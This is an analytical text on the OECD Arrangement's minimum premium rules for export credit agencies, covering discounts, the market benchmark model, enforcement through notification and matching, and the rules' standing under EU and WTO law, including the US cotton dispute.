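An offshore escrow account protects against a government stopping dollars from leaving the country. The oil company's foreign customers pay directly into an account at a first-class bank in a rich country. The account must hold at least six months of debt service, and the company can withdraw money only after it has paid the lender. This may improve the country category by one step, except in category 1, because no lower category has a minimum. For a highly indebted exporter of oil or minerals, the account is a substantial protection, but it doesn't help if war stops production.

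Local currency financing also removes much of the same risk. The buyer repays in its own currency, and the ECA pays any claim in that currency too, so neither payment requires dollars. The discount applies only to the country part, because the borrower can still go bankrupt. It is limited to 20% because war and expropriation remain possible.

Security reduces the buyer part. The maximum value of the credit enhancement factor depends on the kind of security:

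- 0.10 for the right to collect what the borrower's customers owe it.
- 0.25 for a claim on movable property with its own resale value, such as locomotives or construction equipment.
- 0.15 for a claim on fixed equipment, such as a turbine built into a plant.
- The share of the loan held in an escrow account, up to 0.10.

An ECA can combine these up to a total of 0.35, but it can't use both kinds of claim on equipment in one deal. The full 35% reduction applies only to the buyer part, so it lowers the whole premium in the example by about 11%, or $1.4 million. It has no effect on a loan to a government, because the buyer part is already zero. The values are maximums, and the ECA decides how much a particular mortgage or account is worth. An agency competing closely for a deal has an obvious reason to use the full amount.

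The rules limit which premium reductions an ECA can combine. An ECA that uses an offshore escrow account to improve the country category can't also give a discount for security. No similar rule stops it from combining the discounts for security and local currency. With both at their maximum, the company's premium falls from 12.83% to 9.65%.

For loans above 10 million special drawing rights (an International Monetary Fund unit worth somewhat more than a dollar), the ECA must tell the other Participants at least ten days before it commits to any of these reductions. This requirement doesn't apply to a guarantee from inside the borrower's own country, or to security when the borrower is a government. If the reduction comes from a foreign guarantor, an offshore account or local currency, another Participant can ask for a discussion, which can delay the commitment by ten more days but can't block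 the deal.

### The 2023 discount for long loans

The TERM factor reduces the premium by 1.8% for each year of horizon beyond ten, up to a maximum of 15%, reached at about 18.3 years. Only borrowers with a credit quality of BB+ or worse qualify, a group that includes all governments in categories 5 to 7.

The Participants introduced it in July 2023 along with much longer loans. The limit for most projects had been 8.5 years in rich OECD countries and 10 years elsewhere, and it rose to 15. For nuclear and many climate projects, it rose from 18 to 22. Without a discount, premiums on such long loans become very large. For the category 5 company, with two years of disbursement in each case, they are as follows:

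| Repayment period | Minimum without TERM | Minimum with TERM | Saving on $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 13.07% | 12.83% | $0.2 million |
| 15 years | 18.67% | 16.65% | $2.0 million |
| 22 years | 26.51% | 22.53% | $4.0 million |

According to the OECD's history of the rules, the reform was meant to make financing flexible enough for the needs of projects and an "increasingly competitive landscape", and to encourage climate-friendly exports. The industry had been asking for something like it. Respondents to an annual survey by the trade publication TXF, *Market calls for change* (2022), wanted lower minimum premiums for social and environmental projects more than any other change. Global Trade Review's *Coming to an Arrangement* described growing market impatience with a "conservative rulebook". However, the discount isn't limited to green projects, so a coal mine's equipment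 supplier can also use it for an eligible loan.

This seems to relax the floor where a government is most likely to lose money. A weak borrower with a 22-year loan gets the largest discount, and a strong borrower gets none. The official reason, that rivals outside the Arrangement offer cheaper finance, doesn't make a borrower any more likely to repay. If it justified a 15% cut, it could justify further cuts whenever those rivals lowered their prices.

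A better argument is that the old formula probably charged too much for long loans. It added the same amount for every extra year, but losses don't accumulate that way. If 3% of the surviving borrowers default each year, about 26% will have defaulted after ten years and 46% after twenty, which is less than twice as many. Weak companies that survive their first years also tend to become safer, while strong ones have more room to deteriorate, so it is reasonable to give the discount only to weak borrowers. The borrower also pays the premium at the start, while the ECA may pay the claims fifteen years later and can earn interest in the meantime.

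Long before the reform, the OECD's 2014 discussion note for aid statisticians reported its Export Credit Division's view that the minimum rates were "extremely unsuitable for long tenors and high risks". The Participants had designed them for loans of no more than 12 years. At the rates then in force, covering the whole of a loan with a 30-year horizon to a category 7 government cost 39.8% of the principal.

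So some discount seems justified, but the OECD's history gives no loss data to support either the rate of 1.8% a year or the 15% cap. The discount also produces an odd result in category 4, where governments don't qualify but even the best private companies (CC1) do, because their equivalent rating is BB+ or BB. At a 20-year horizon, the government pays 11.35%. The company would pay 13.35% without the discount, but with it also pays 11.35%. The discount cancels the entire charge for the company's own risk, although the company is supposed to be riskier than its government. This suggests that the Participants added the discount to the existing formula without fully reworking the relative prices.

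### How the rates are supposed to be corrected

Any fixed table of rates will be wrong in places, and conditions change, so the 1997 Knaepen Package provided for "premium feedback tools" to check whether the rates were adequate. Under the current text, the Participants must use these tools regularly to monitor the minimums and adjust them up or down.

The tools rely on the ECAs' own experience, including the premiums they have collected and the claims they have paid, and on what private markets charge for credit risk. The ECAs' record builds slowly, since a loan made under the 2023 rules could go bad in the 2040s, and one large default can distort it. Market prices are available immediately, but they include the investor's profit and change with market sentiment. The text doesn't specify how to weigh the two when they conflict, or how large a gap should lead to a change.

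They can easily conflict. In the 2014 note, four donor governments put the market's risk premium for a category 5 country at 4 percentage points a year. The minimum for the category 5 government above works out at 1.4 points a year, or under 2 with discounting at 5%. By the market's standard, the floor is far too low. But ECAs don't need a private investor's return, and they have often recovered money from defaulting governments through the Paris Club, so their actual losses may support a much lower rate than the market does. Whether they do depends on the ECAs' long-run results.

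According to the Export Credit Division's 2014 note, the original rates were "politically-negotiated" and had no link to the market or any other empirical basis. The division was arguing against using the rates to measure how generous aid loans were, so it had a reason to stress their faults. But its staff serve as the secretariat for the rules, so their view is hard to dismiss. The rates do rise with country risk, the length of the loan and the buyer's credit risk, which ranks borrowers sensibly but doesn't show that the rates are high enough or low enough overall.

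The tools have also led to few changes. The country rates stayed the same from 1999 until the Participants revised them in 2010. The values of a and b and the surcharges for 100% cover are the same in the 2014 note and the 2026 text. The only general change to the level of the minimums over that period was the TERM discount, which lowered them. The Participants may have checked the rates repeatedly and found them adequate, or they may not have wanted to reopen a difficult negotiation. An outsider can't tell which without published results from the tools.

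Political pressure now comes mainly from those who want lower rates. Business at OECD's *Towards a More Coherent and Competitive Export Finance Framework* (2026) asks for a further 15% off the premium for sustainable projects. It argues that since 2009 the agencies have collected far more in premiums than they paid in claims and operating costs. Even if that is true of the whole portfolio, it doesn't follow that premiums on sustainable projects are too high. Many of these projects would use long loans under the 2023 terms, which are too recent to have much of a loss record.

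The text also required a comprehensive review of the premium rules by 31 December 2024, with special emphasis on pricing in rich countries. No outcome appears to have been published, and the January 2026 version still contains the expired deadline. The OECD's history lists no change to the formula after July 2023. In March 2026 the OECD's *Information note for guidance on premium rules for officially supported export credits* (2026) revised the guidance for rich countries, but its main change was to a discount rate and resulted from the earlier interest rate reform.

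The old deadline doesn't prove that the Participants missed the review. The same text still contains an April 2024 deadline for reviewing support for local costs, so the OECD may not have removed old dates. The Participants may have finished the review and decided to keep the rates unchanged, or they may have postponed it, as they did when they delayed an earlier premium review by a year to the end of 2019.

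## Minimum premiums where a private market sets a price

For buyers in rich countries, the minimum premium follows private prices rather than the formula for categories 1 to 7. A power company in Germany, Chile or Poland (all on EXIM's list of such countries) can usually borrow from banks or sell bonds without help from an exporter's government. So an ECA that undercharges there takes business from private lenders as well as costing its own taxpayers money.

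### A rule without a number

Until early 2017, the Arrangement forbade ECAs to undercut the private market in rich countries but set no minimum premium. Under the last text before the change, issued in February 2016, an ECA compared each loan with one or more market benchmarks, choosing from a list whichever it deemed "most appropriate" (OECD, 2016). If market information was poor, or the loan was below 10 million special drawing rights, the ECA had to charge at least the category 1 minimum for a buyer of the same quality.

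Croall, then deputy director for pricing at the British ECA, listed six kinds of benchmark in *What next?*, a September 2011 article for corporate treasurers. They included the price that banks charged for the part of the loan the ECA didn't cover, the buyer's own bonds, comparable bank loans and the buyer's credit default swaps. (In a credit default swap, or CDS, one party pays a regular fee and the other pays out if a named borrower defaults, so the fee is a direct price for default risk.) Croall thought the list an improvement, but wrote that the duty not to undercut the market still depended "essentially on 'best endeavours'", unlike the new aircraft minimums, which followed market data every quarter.

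Benchmarks can give quite different prices for the same buyer. In illustrations the OECD later published for one hypothetical loan, the buyer's CDS implied a premium of 4.09% of the principal, its bonds 3.86% and a syndicated bank loan 2.80%. On $100 million, the gap between the highest and the lowest is about $1.3 million. The old rule had no test of which benchmark was the most appropriate, so one ECA could have used the bank loan and its rival the CDS, and both could have claimed to follow the market.

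The fallback gave ECAs another choice. In Croall's table, the category 1 minimum for a similar loan to a BB+ company was 3.07%. An ECA facing a CDS price of 4.09% could argue that the swap traded too rarely to be reliable and charge 3.07% instead. It might well have been right, but a rival ECA had no agreed standard for checking the claim.

The Participants negotiated for more than five years before they agreed on new rules in November 2016, so the talks must have begun around the time the 2011 rules took effect, or earlier.

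### The blended benchmark model

The new rules kept the principle of following the market and added a number. An online calculator, open to anyone on the OECD's website, now gives a minimum premium for any combination of credit rating and loan length. The model behind it has the official name "Through the Cycle Market Benchmark Blended with Actuarial Premium". It combines two yearly charges:

- The bond premium is the extra yield that investors demand on American corporate bonds with the buyer's rating, compared with dollar swap rates (a standard measure of the cost of fixed-rate money).
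- The actuarial premium is an estimate of what the cover will cost, given how often companies with that rating have defaulted in the past.

The OECD note gives the formulas, which amount to this:

```
actuarial premium         = yearly default rate × 0.50 × 1.20

minimum actuarial premium = the larger of the actuarial premium
                            and 0.15% a year

model minimum             = the larger of
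                            0.65 × bond premium + 0.35 × actuarial premium
                            and the minimum actuarial premium
```

The model calculates the default rate by averaging the records of Moody's, S&P and Fitch and dividing by the length of the loan. The factor of 0.50 assumes that lenders lose half of what a defaulting company owes them. The factor of 1.20 adds a fifth for other costs.

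Suppose, using invented numbers, that 0.8% of companies with the buyer's rating default each year and that their bonds pay 1.3 percentage points (130 basis points) above the swap rate.

1. The actuarial premium is 0.8% × 0.50 × 1.20 = 0.48%, or 48 basis points a year.
2. The bond part is 0.65 × 130 = 84.5, and the actuarial part is 0.35 × 48 = 16.8.
3. The minimum is about 101 basis points a year.

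These inputs come close to the OECD's own example, which also produces 101 basis points. The buyer is a BB+ company, just below investment grade. It draws the loan over 12 months and repays it over five years, and the ECA covers 95%. That cover reduces the charge to 96 basis points a year. The average dollar stays outstanding for 3.25 years, so the total is about 3.1% of the principal. Because the buyer pays at the start, the calculator discounts this to 2.92%, or $2.92 million on a $100 million loan. The minimum actuarial premium for the same loan is 47 basis points a year, or 1.39% up front. (The example uses a discount rate of only 1.48%, so it probably dates from the years of low interest rates, and today's minimum may differ.)

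In the invented case, investors charge nearly three times the actuarial premium because they also want a return for bearing the risk. The model's minimum is a blend of the actuarial premium and the bond market's price, so it is below the market price whenever investors charge more than the actuarial premium. Here the minimum is 101 basis points, 22% below the market price of 130.

The OECD nevertheless describes the model as ensuring that ECAs "do not undercut the private market". That is only roughly true. An ECA could argue for a lower minimum for some buyers, since an average of American bonds is a loose guide to a particular Polish utility, and a bank that knows the utility well might charge it less. But the actuarial share lowers the minimum for every buyer, including those for whom the bond price is right. The OECD gives no reason for weights of 65% and 35%. In the invented example,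 moving another ten points of weight from bonds to default rates would lower the minimum by about 8 basis points.

The minimum actuarial premium matters in two situations. The first is when the buyer's default rate is below 0.25% a year. The formula then gives less than 15 basis points, so the fixed minimum applies instead. The second is when investors charge less than the actuarial premium, as they might near the end of a credit boom. The blend would then fall below the actuarial premium, but the ECA would still have to charge that premium in full.

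Every January, the calculator takes in bond prices from the previous 12 months. If spreads double in March, the minimum won't reflect the increase until the following January. Outsiders can check the result for any loan but not the underlying data, which the providers don't allow the OECD to republish.

The model also depends on the rating that the ECA enters. OECD rules let an ECA rate a company at most one notch better than a rating agency does. For an unrated company, the limit is two notches above its government. If that government is rated AAA, the second limit has no effect, because no higher rating exists. The ECA then only has to notify the other Participants of a strong grade.

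### When an ECA may charge less than the model

An ECA may go below the model in three cases. In each it must notify the other Participants in advance.

The first is when the buyer's own bonds or CDS trade at a lower price. These prices measure the buyer's risk better than an average for its rating does, provided they are genuine market prices. A bond must be senior and pay a fixed rate, and investors must hold at least $300 million of it ($150 million if it is below investment grade). The guidance recommends choosing a bond whose remaining life matches the loan's and averaging its price over a month. If the buyer has no bonds or swaps, the ECA may use those of its parent, subsidiary or sister company, as long as that company has the same agency rating as the buyer. Otherwise the two companies must pass seven tests of closeness, including that a sale of the buyer by the group is "very hard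 to conceive".

This exception can only lower the minimum. If the buyer's bonds imply 71 basis points and the model gives 101, the ECA may charge 71. If the bonds imply 135, as in one of the OECD's illustrations, the minimum is still 101, because an ECA that uses the model doesn't have to look at other benchmarks. Suppose buyers' bonds are equally likely to trade 30 basis points above the model or 30 below. An ECA that always takes the lower figure will charge 101 half the time and 71 the other half, an average of 86, although the market's average is 101. The old dispute over the choice of benchmark has narrowed, but ECAs can still choose and have an incentive to do so.

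The second case is security. An ECA may take up to 15% off the premium for a claim on movable equipment or up to 10% for a claim on fixed equipment, but not both. It may take off up to another 10% for money held in an escrow account. (The guidance note gives 10 basis points, which looks like a slip, since the Arrangement gives 10%.) The total discount can't exceed 25%, which would reduce the 101 basis points in the example to about 76. An ECA can also apply the discount to a price from the buyer's own bonds. If the bonds imply 60 basis points, 25% off would give 45, which is below the actuarial minimum of 47, so the minimum would apply.

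The third case is a syndicated loan, in which several lenders share one loan. The loan must either finance a separate project company, which repays it out of the project's earnings, or give the lenders a first claim on the asset it pays for. Private lenders must provide at least 25% without official support, and everyone must have the same financial terms and security. The ECA may then match the private lenders' price.

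An ECA that lends directly can compare its total charge with the banks'. One that only insures or guarantees must work out how much of the banks' charge covers the buyer's risk. Suppose, again with invented inputs, that the banks charge 180 basis points above a floating market rate. The ECA may subtract an estimate of their funding costs, for which it can use the CDS price of the lowest-rated bank in the group if that bank is rated at least BBB. If the estimate is 68 points, 112 remain. Subtracting the maximum of 15 points for administration leaves 97. In the OECD's illustration, which uses the same figure, the ECA may charge 97 even though the model gives 101.

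This method relies on the banks pricing their own share seriously, which they normally have reason to do with a quarter of the loan at stake. But a bank that expects large arranging fees, or hopes for other business from the buyer, may accept a low margin on its quarter, and the ECA could then copy that margin for the other three-quarters. Under the guidance, when private institutions guarantee the loan alongside the ECA, the ECA should assess such fees and check that its private partners receive no extra payment or protection. The guidance describes no equivalent check for ordinary loan syndicates.

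The actuarial minimum limits almost all of these reductions.

| How the ECA sets the price | Can it go below the model? | Does the actuarial minimum apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | – | Yes |
| Other bank loans or sector price curves | No | Yes |
| The buyer's own bonds or CDS | Yes | Yes |
| Discount for security | Yes, up to 25% off | Yes |
| Pure cover in a syndicate | Yes | Yes |
| Direct loan that matches the syndicate's total cost | Yes | No |

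The exception in the last row could matter when two governments support rival bids. If the banks price the buyer's risk at 40 basis points, an ECA that guarantees its share must charge 47, but one that lends directly can match the banks. On a $100 million loan like the one above, the gap is worth roughly $200,000. The direct lender may still make money, because its government can often borrow more cheaply than the banks and keeps the difference. But the rule gives an advantage to countries whose ECAs lend directly.

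### The volatility cap

Bond spreads can rise quickly in a financial crisis, so the Participants limited how far the minimum premium may follow them. The OECD calls this limit a "backstop", but "volatility cap" is clearer, since "backstop" usually means a promise to pay extreme losses.

The cap depends on the five-year premium for companies rated B, which is well below investment grade. If the model's figure for these companies exceeds 1.35 times the average bond spread since 1993, the cap applies to all ratings. It lowers any premium above 1.35 times its own long-run average to that level. The resulting minimum can't be lower than the previous year's rate or half the model's figure.

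Suppose the long-run average for B-rated companies is 400 basis points, last year's minimum was 420, and the model now gives 700. The cap reduces the minimum to 540. If a more severe crisis led the model to give 1,200, the minimum would be 600, because the half-way limit would exceed 540.

At 540 instead of 700, the ECA can charge about $5 million less on a $100 million loan like the one in the OECD's example, before discounting. A government could therefore undercut the market most when private lenders are most worried about default, and on loans to some of the weakest companies. The argument for allowing this is that prices in a panic partly reflect a shortage of investors with money to lend. Governments can still borrow, and buyers need ECAs most when banks withdraw. That seems a good reason for some cap, but not obviously for this one, since the OECD doesn't explain why the multiple is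 1.35.

No equivalent rule applies in booms. When investors become careless and spreads fall far below their long-run average, the minimum falls too, and only the default record limits how far it can fall.

### Higher prices in rich countries

TXF's *New OECD ECA regulation* (2017) reported that the new rules raised the cost of cover in rich countries and gave borrowers elsewhere a significant premium advantage.

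There is little sign of such an advantage for the BB+ company, which would pay 2.92% in a rich country, by the OECD's example, and 3.07% in category 1. The gap could be large for weaker companies, because category 1 has a single minimum for every company rated BB- or worse, which is 4.31% for a loan of this length. Croall reported in 2011 that his agency would have preferred finer distinctions here.

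Suppose 4% of B-rated companies default each year and their bonds pay 450 basis points above the swap rate. In a rich country, the model would give about 377 basis points a year, or 11.6% of the principal before discounting. Even the actuarial minimum would be 7.4%. Under the category 1 table, a company with the same rating in a slightly riskier country could pay 4.31%, which wouldn't cover its expected losses on these figures. The table may charge weak companies too little, so the higher price in the rich country isn't necessarily wrong.

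### Market prices and loss records

One of the model's two sources is a market price. This requires private investors who take the same kind of risk with their own money and trade it often enough for the price to be reliable. The rules on minimum bond size and one-month averages serve this purpose. The investors must also expect to bear any losses themselves. If they think a government will rescue the borrower, they will accept too low a price, and an ECA that matches it will undercharge too. This is probably why the 25% private share of a syndicate must have no official support.

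A loss record needs many similar cases over a long period and an agreed definition of a loss. Corporate lending has an unusually good record because rating agencies have graded thousands of companies and counted which of them defaulted. Even so, the Participants had to set the 50% loss rate and the 20% addition for costs by convention. An AI catastrophe has never happened, so there is no default rate to enter in the formula.

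Market prices and the loss record can partly correct each other, but the loss record is more useful on its own. A government that knows its expected losses can set a break-even premium without a private market. It can't tell from a market price alone whether the premium will cover those losses.

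## How the floor is enforced

The ECA that sells the cover calculates the minimum premium, whether from the formula or from market prices, and no outside body approves the result before the government commits itself. The Participants have to detect undercutting by one another, and their main sanction is to match the low premium. EU and WTO law support this system, but the WTO test applies to a whole guarantee programme, so a government could underprice a single loan without failing it.

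### What an ECA must tell its rivals

Under the OECD text, an ECA must notify the other Participants at least ten calendar days before it commits to a loan that has certain features and, in general, exceeds 10 million special drawing rights (SDR). The International Monetary Fund bases the SDR's value on the dollar, euro, renminbi, yen and pound. In recent years, 10 million SDR has been worth roughly $13 million to $15 million.

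Many of the listed features are the premium reductions and generous buyer grades described earlier. Others make the loan more generous, such as a repayment term of more than ten years, an irregular repayment schedule, or support for local costs worth more than 15% of the export contract. For some features, such as a foreign guarantor, and for climate adaptation projects, a rival's request for a discussion adds another ten days. The ECA must report its final decision afterwards, but rivals can't block it.

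The delay gives rivals time to respond. Once it has passed, another Participant may offer the same terms, so an ECA can't use a notified discount to win an order without its rivals knowing.

These notices reveal lawful discounts, but they don't reveal cheating. Take the earlier example of a $100 million loan to the government of a category 5 country, with ten years of repayment and a standard insurance policy. The minimum premium is 8.73%. The loan has none of the listed features, so the ECA needn't tell anyone about it in advance. If the ECA charged 6.73%, saving the buyer $2 million, no notice would show it. After committing, the ECA must report the repayment terms of every loan, but the article that creates this duty doesn't mention the premium on loans that needed no notice. (The reporting form may ask for it anyway.)

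An ECA that is suspicious of a rival's terms and has an application for the same project may send the rival an enquiry stating the best terms it would itself support. The rival must reply within seven calendar days with the best indication it can give of its likely decision. Participants must also agree within ten working days to a request for a face-to-face meeting. In practice, the buyer is probably a quicker source. The buyer gains if a second ECA hears about the first one's low premium and cuts its own, but this also gives the buyer a reason to exaggerate.

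### Challenging an offer

Suppose agency A hears on a Monday that agency B has offered to cover this loan for 6.73%. Article 42 of the Arrangement provides for a quick challenge:

1. A tells the OECD secretariat. It needs only "reasonable grounds to believe" that B's terms are more generous than the rules allow. The secretariat passes the information to the other Participants immediately.
2. By Wednesday, B must clarify its terms.
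3. Any Participant, whether or not it has an exporter in the race, can then ask for a special meeting, which the secretariat must organise within five working days. If someone asks on Wednesday, the meeting takes place by the following Wednesday.
4. B's terms can't take effect until the meeting has reached an outcome.

B may be able to justify its price. If the government of a category 4 country guarantees the whole loan, for example, the minimum falls to 6.40% and the offer is lawful, though B would still have to give notice of the guarantee before committing. If B can't justify its price, it can raise it or withdraw.

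B can also refuse to change anything. Article 42 gives the meeting no power to impose a premium, fine B or cancel the deal. The freeze on B's terms is useful because a buyer in a hurry may prefer a bidder whose financing isn't under dispute. But the freeze ends with the meeting and, like the rest of the agreement, is non-binding. If B persists, A's remaining option is to match the offer.

### Matching as a penalty and a leak

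Article 17 lets a Participant match another government's terms, even when they fall below the minimum. The matching offer counts as complying with the Arrangement. If B breaks the rules by charging 6.73%, A may therefore charge 6.73% without breaking them.

Before matching, a Participant must make "every reasonable effort" to verify that the terms it has heard about really have government support. It must also notify all the other Participants, using the notification procedure the original terms required. If the waiting period would run past the bid deadline, it need only announce its intention to match as early as possible. These steps date from a 2004 revision of the text. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the application of certain guidelines*, which presented the revision, the Participants added a minimum procedure to prevent purely unilateral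 action.

Matching can deter undercutting because it removes the advantage. In the earlier example, two governments competed for an order that each valued at $10 million, and each got an average of $5 million per tender when both kept to a 6% premium. A government that cut its premium to 4% got $8 million if its rival did nothing but only $4 million if its rival matched, so it would be worse off undercutting a rival that was sure to match. The threat to match is credible because the rival gets $4 million by matching and nothing otherwise.

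The rival has to find out in time, however. If it discovers and matches the cut with probability *p*, undercutting yields an average of 8 − 4*p*, in millions of dollars. This is more than 5 whenever *p* is below 75%. For a cut of one percentage point instead of two, the undercutting government gets $9 million if it escapes notice and $4.5 million if it doesn't, so the chance of discovery has to reach 89%. Small cuts are thus harder to deter, and they are probably also harder to notice. (A very small cut may not win the order, which limits the problem.)

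Matching also penalizes the country that responds to underpricing rather than the one that started it. When country A matches country B's premium, A takes on an underpriced risk and the foreign buyer keeps the savings. A fine would make B pay at no cost to A, but the Participants have no one to collect it.

The larger problem is that Article 17 also lets Participants match offers from governments outside the Arrangement. If a Chinese state lender offers cover at 5%, it breaks no promise, because China isn't a Participant. Every Participant with a bidder in the tender may then charge 5% too, so the minimum no longer applies to that order. Matching has no deterrent effect under the rules in this case, because the outsider never agreed to a floor that it could return to.

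An outsider's terms are also harder to verify. Participants must answer each other's questions, but non-Participants have no such duty. The text refers to matching terms "assumed to be offered", which suggests that an ECA may act without proof if it has made a reasonable effort to find some. Suppose A wrongly believes that an outsider is charging 5% and matches it. Rivals who receive A's notice can then match A, and the whole group ends up at 5%.

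Even so, the Participants have an understandable reason to accept this leak. If they had to keep to the minimum while outsiders undercut them, their exporters would lose orders, and some governments would probably leave the Arrangement. The floor still protects treasuries in tenders where outsiders don't compete. How much it protects them overall depends on how often outsiders compete and how far they undercut the minimum.

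Matching doesn't override a government's other international obligations, and Article 17 requires the government to take them into account. A matching offer can therefore comply with the Arrangement and still violate WTO law, an issue that came up in the disputes between Brazil and Canada over regional jets.

### Common lines

Participants can also agree in advance to depart from the normal terms, through an agreement called a common line. It may apply to one project or more generally. For example, if several Participants' exporters are bidding for a railway, one government could propose a common line that allows all Participants to charge 10% less than the minimum premium.

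A Participant proposing a common line sends the proposal to the secretariat, which circulates it without naming the proposer on the register. Other Participants can ask the secretariat who proposed it, but the secretariat may answer only orally. They have 20 calendar days to accept, reject or suggest changes. If no one has rejected the proposal by then, those who haven't answered get eight more days, after which silence counts as acceptance. The common line takes effect three days after the secretariat announces the result, so the process takes about a month if nobody objects.

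A single rejection blocks a common line, but a Participant that says it has no position because no exporter has approached it counts as accepting. This makes sense because most members have no stake in most projects, and the busiest officials would otherwise delay everyone else. However, a departure from the floor can then pass without most governments having judged it worthwhile. The governments most likely to study the proposal are those with exporters competing for the project, and these governments may all want cheaper cover.

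A common line normally lasts two years and can be extended. An ECA that uses one for an export credit must notify each deal. A common line is slower than matching and requires every Participant to agree or at least stay silent, but it keeps bidders on equal terms from the start because no government has to undercut first.

### Confidentiality and withdrawal

Communications between the governments' contact points are confidential. This probably makes the system work better among ECAs, which would share less about a live bid if the buyer or the press could read what they sent. The Participants do undertake to share information about notifications with governments outside the group, and they must answer an outside government's question about a competing offer if that government would do the same for them.

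Taxpayers see much less. The secretariat publishes agreed common lines and country categories, but the confidentiality rule covers enquiries, challenges and replies. A parliament couldn't learn from the public lists how often its ECA had matched an offer below the minimum, and an outside researcher couldn't compare the number of challenges with the number of undercuts. A low number of challenges would be hard to interpret anyway, because it could mean either that governments comply or that they don't catch each other breaking the rules.

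The secretariat reports every two years on how often governments use irregular repayment schedules, and if the share exceeds 30%, the Participants must review the rules on repayment terms. The premium rules have no similar automatic review, for example when matching reaches a certain share of deals.

A government can leave by giving 180 days' notice, and the rules still apply to it during that period. Because an ECA can't fix its terms more than six months before its final commitment, most offers open on the day of the notice would become final or expire before the government was free. It therefore can't leave to win a tender next month. The other Participants also have half a year to negotiate or prepare their response, but the text provides no penalty for leaving.

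### The rules as EU law

EU member states don't have this choice, because *Regulation (EU) No 1233/2011* (2011) states that the Arrangement's guidelines "shall apply in the Union", and an EU regulation directly binds every member state. If the French ECA charges less than the minimum without a valid reason, France breaks EU law as well as a gentlemen's agreement. The European Commission can take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice for this.

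When the Participants amend the Arrangement, the Commission updates the annexed text to match. The update takes effect if neither the European Parliament nor the Council (the member states' governments) objects within two months, a period either can extend by another two months. In urgent cases, the update applies immediately and remains in force unless one of them objects.

The updating power addressed the risk that the regulation would fall behind the Arrangement. In November 2011 the regulation annexed a version of the Arrangement with minimum premiums only for country and sovereign risk, although the Participants' own text had included minimums for buyer risk since September. For a while, the binding text was therefore weaker than the voluntary one. The annex also included renewable energy terms for a trial period that had ended in June 2007.

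Each member state must also send the Commission an annual report on its ECA's assets, liabilities, claims, recoveries, new commitments and premiums. The Commission reviews the reports for the European Parliament and evaluates whether the ECAs meet their EU obligations. These figures could show that an agency is losing money overall, but they are unlikely to reveal a single underpriced loan, which a rival bidder's ECA is better placed to detect.

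The regulation also includes the right to match, so EU law doesn't stop a member state from going below the minimum when a rival has done so. And it binds only one of the eleven Participants, although that one represents 27 countries. (EU state aid control, which limits governments' help to firms in the single market, is a separate system.)

### What WTO law requires of premiums

WTO rules bind all the Participants, as well as China. The Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures (ASCM) prohibits subsidies that depend on exports, and its Annex I lists examples. Items (j) and (k) deal with export credits.

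Under item (j), which covers guarantees and insurance, a government gives an export subsidy if its premiums are too low to cover a programme's operating costs and losses over the long term. The Arrangement's adequacy principle closely follows this test, but item (j) doesn't mention the Arrangement or any other outside standard.

Item (k) covers official loans. A government gives an export subsidy if it lends to support exports at less than its own cost of funds, or pays part of the cost of the credit, to secure a material advantage. But under an exception known as the safe harbour, if a government applies the interest rate provisions of an international agreement that fits the description of the Arrangement, credits that conform to those provisions don't count as prohibited export subsidies. The government doesn't have to be a member of the agreement, so Brazil or China could use the exception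 by following its provisions.

The safe harbour therefore protects the minimum interest rate but not the minimum premium:

| What the government charges | WTO rule | Does following the Arrangement protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Interest on a fixed-rate official loan | Item (k) | Yes, against a claim that it is a prohibited export subsidy |
| Premium for a guarantee or insurance | Item (j) | No, though the minimum premium may serve as evidence |

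Item (k)'s exception doesn't apply to pure cover, because the state sets no interest rate. An ECA that charges the minimum premium on every guarantee could therefore still lose a WTO case if its programme loses money over the long run. Charging half the minimum on one loan doesn't necessarily break item (j), because the test applies to the whole programme.

It is less clear how the exception applies to a direct loan made at the minimum interest rate but with too little premium for the risk. The exception refers only to interest rate provisions, but the Arrangement forbids governments to use official lending to offset a missing premium. A government that undercharged the premium would have a weaker claim that its loan conformed to the rules, so charging both minimums in full would be safer.

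### The cotton case

Brazil's complaint about American cotton subsidies shows how the WTO applies item (j). *United States* (Davey and Sapir, 2010), a commentary on the second round of the case, traces the dispute to 2002. Most of the dispute concerned payments to cotton farmers, but Brazil also challenged three programmes that guaranteed loans to foreign buyers of American farm goods. The Commodity Credit Corporation (CCC), part of the US Department of Agriculture, ran all three. The largest, GSM 102, covered loans of 90 days to three years, and American law capped its fee at 1% of the guaranteed amount.

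The WTO's subsidy rules applied to these guarantees, but the Arrangement's minimum premiums didn't, because the Arrangement doesn't cover agricultural commodities. A panel, which hears WTO cases first, found that the premiums were too low to cover long-term costs, and the Appellate Body agreed in March 2005. The United States then closed the other two programmes and raised GSM 102 fees by an average of 23%, with higher fees for riskier countries, but kept the 1% cap. Brazil argued that these changes weren't enough, and the case returned to the WTO.

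In its report on that second round, *United States* (2008), the WTO Appellate Body called the test under item (j) "essentially financial". The panel must decide whether premiums cover costs and losses, but it need not calculate the exact shortfall or use a particular accounting method. It should look first at the financial results. How the programme works is secondary evidence, useful when the figures are missing or need support.

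Here the figures pointed in both directions:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| US budget forecasts for new guarantees, 2006–2008 | Loss |
| Later US re-estimates for guarantees from 1992–2006 | $403 million profit |
| CCC accounts at September 2006 | $220 million of expected net losses on outstanding guarantees |
| Cash received and paid out, 1992–2005 | $689 million loss |

The cash figures looked worst for the United States, but they left out money that the CCC still expected to recover from rescheduled debts. The re-estimates included expected recoveries and drew on experience with each year's guarantees. For the guarantees of 1992 to 2002, the re-estimates went from a net cost of $230 million in the original case to a profit of $926 million by the second round.

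The panel gave little weight to the re-estimates because they were only estimates, but relied heavily on the initial forecasts, which were also estimates. The Appellate Body rejected this reasoning as inconsistent. At the hearing, it tried to reconcile the re-estimates with the CCC's accounts, but neither side could explain the difference. It concluded that a profit and a loss were about equally likely.

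The case was therefore decided on the secondary evidence. The panel had found that the OECD minimum premiums were on average 106% higher than GSM 102 fees, or slightly more than double. It stressed that the minimums were not a legal benchmark under item (j) and that a small gap might mean nothing, but it thought a gap this large suggested that the American fees were too low. The Appellate Body accepted this use of the comparison.

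The panel also found that GSM 102 fees roughly doubled between the safest and the riskiest eligible countries. Ex-Im Bank's fees for similar insurance started at about the same level but rose much more steeply. Under the OECD's current coefficients, a three-year loan to a government has a minimum premium of 0.62% in category 1 and 3.90% in category 6, ignoring any disbursement period. A fee capped at 1% may therefore be adequate for the first loan but not for the second.

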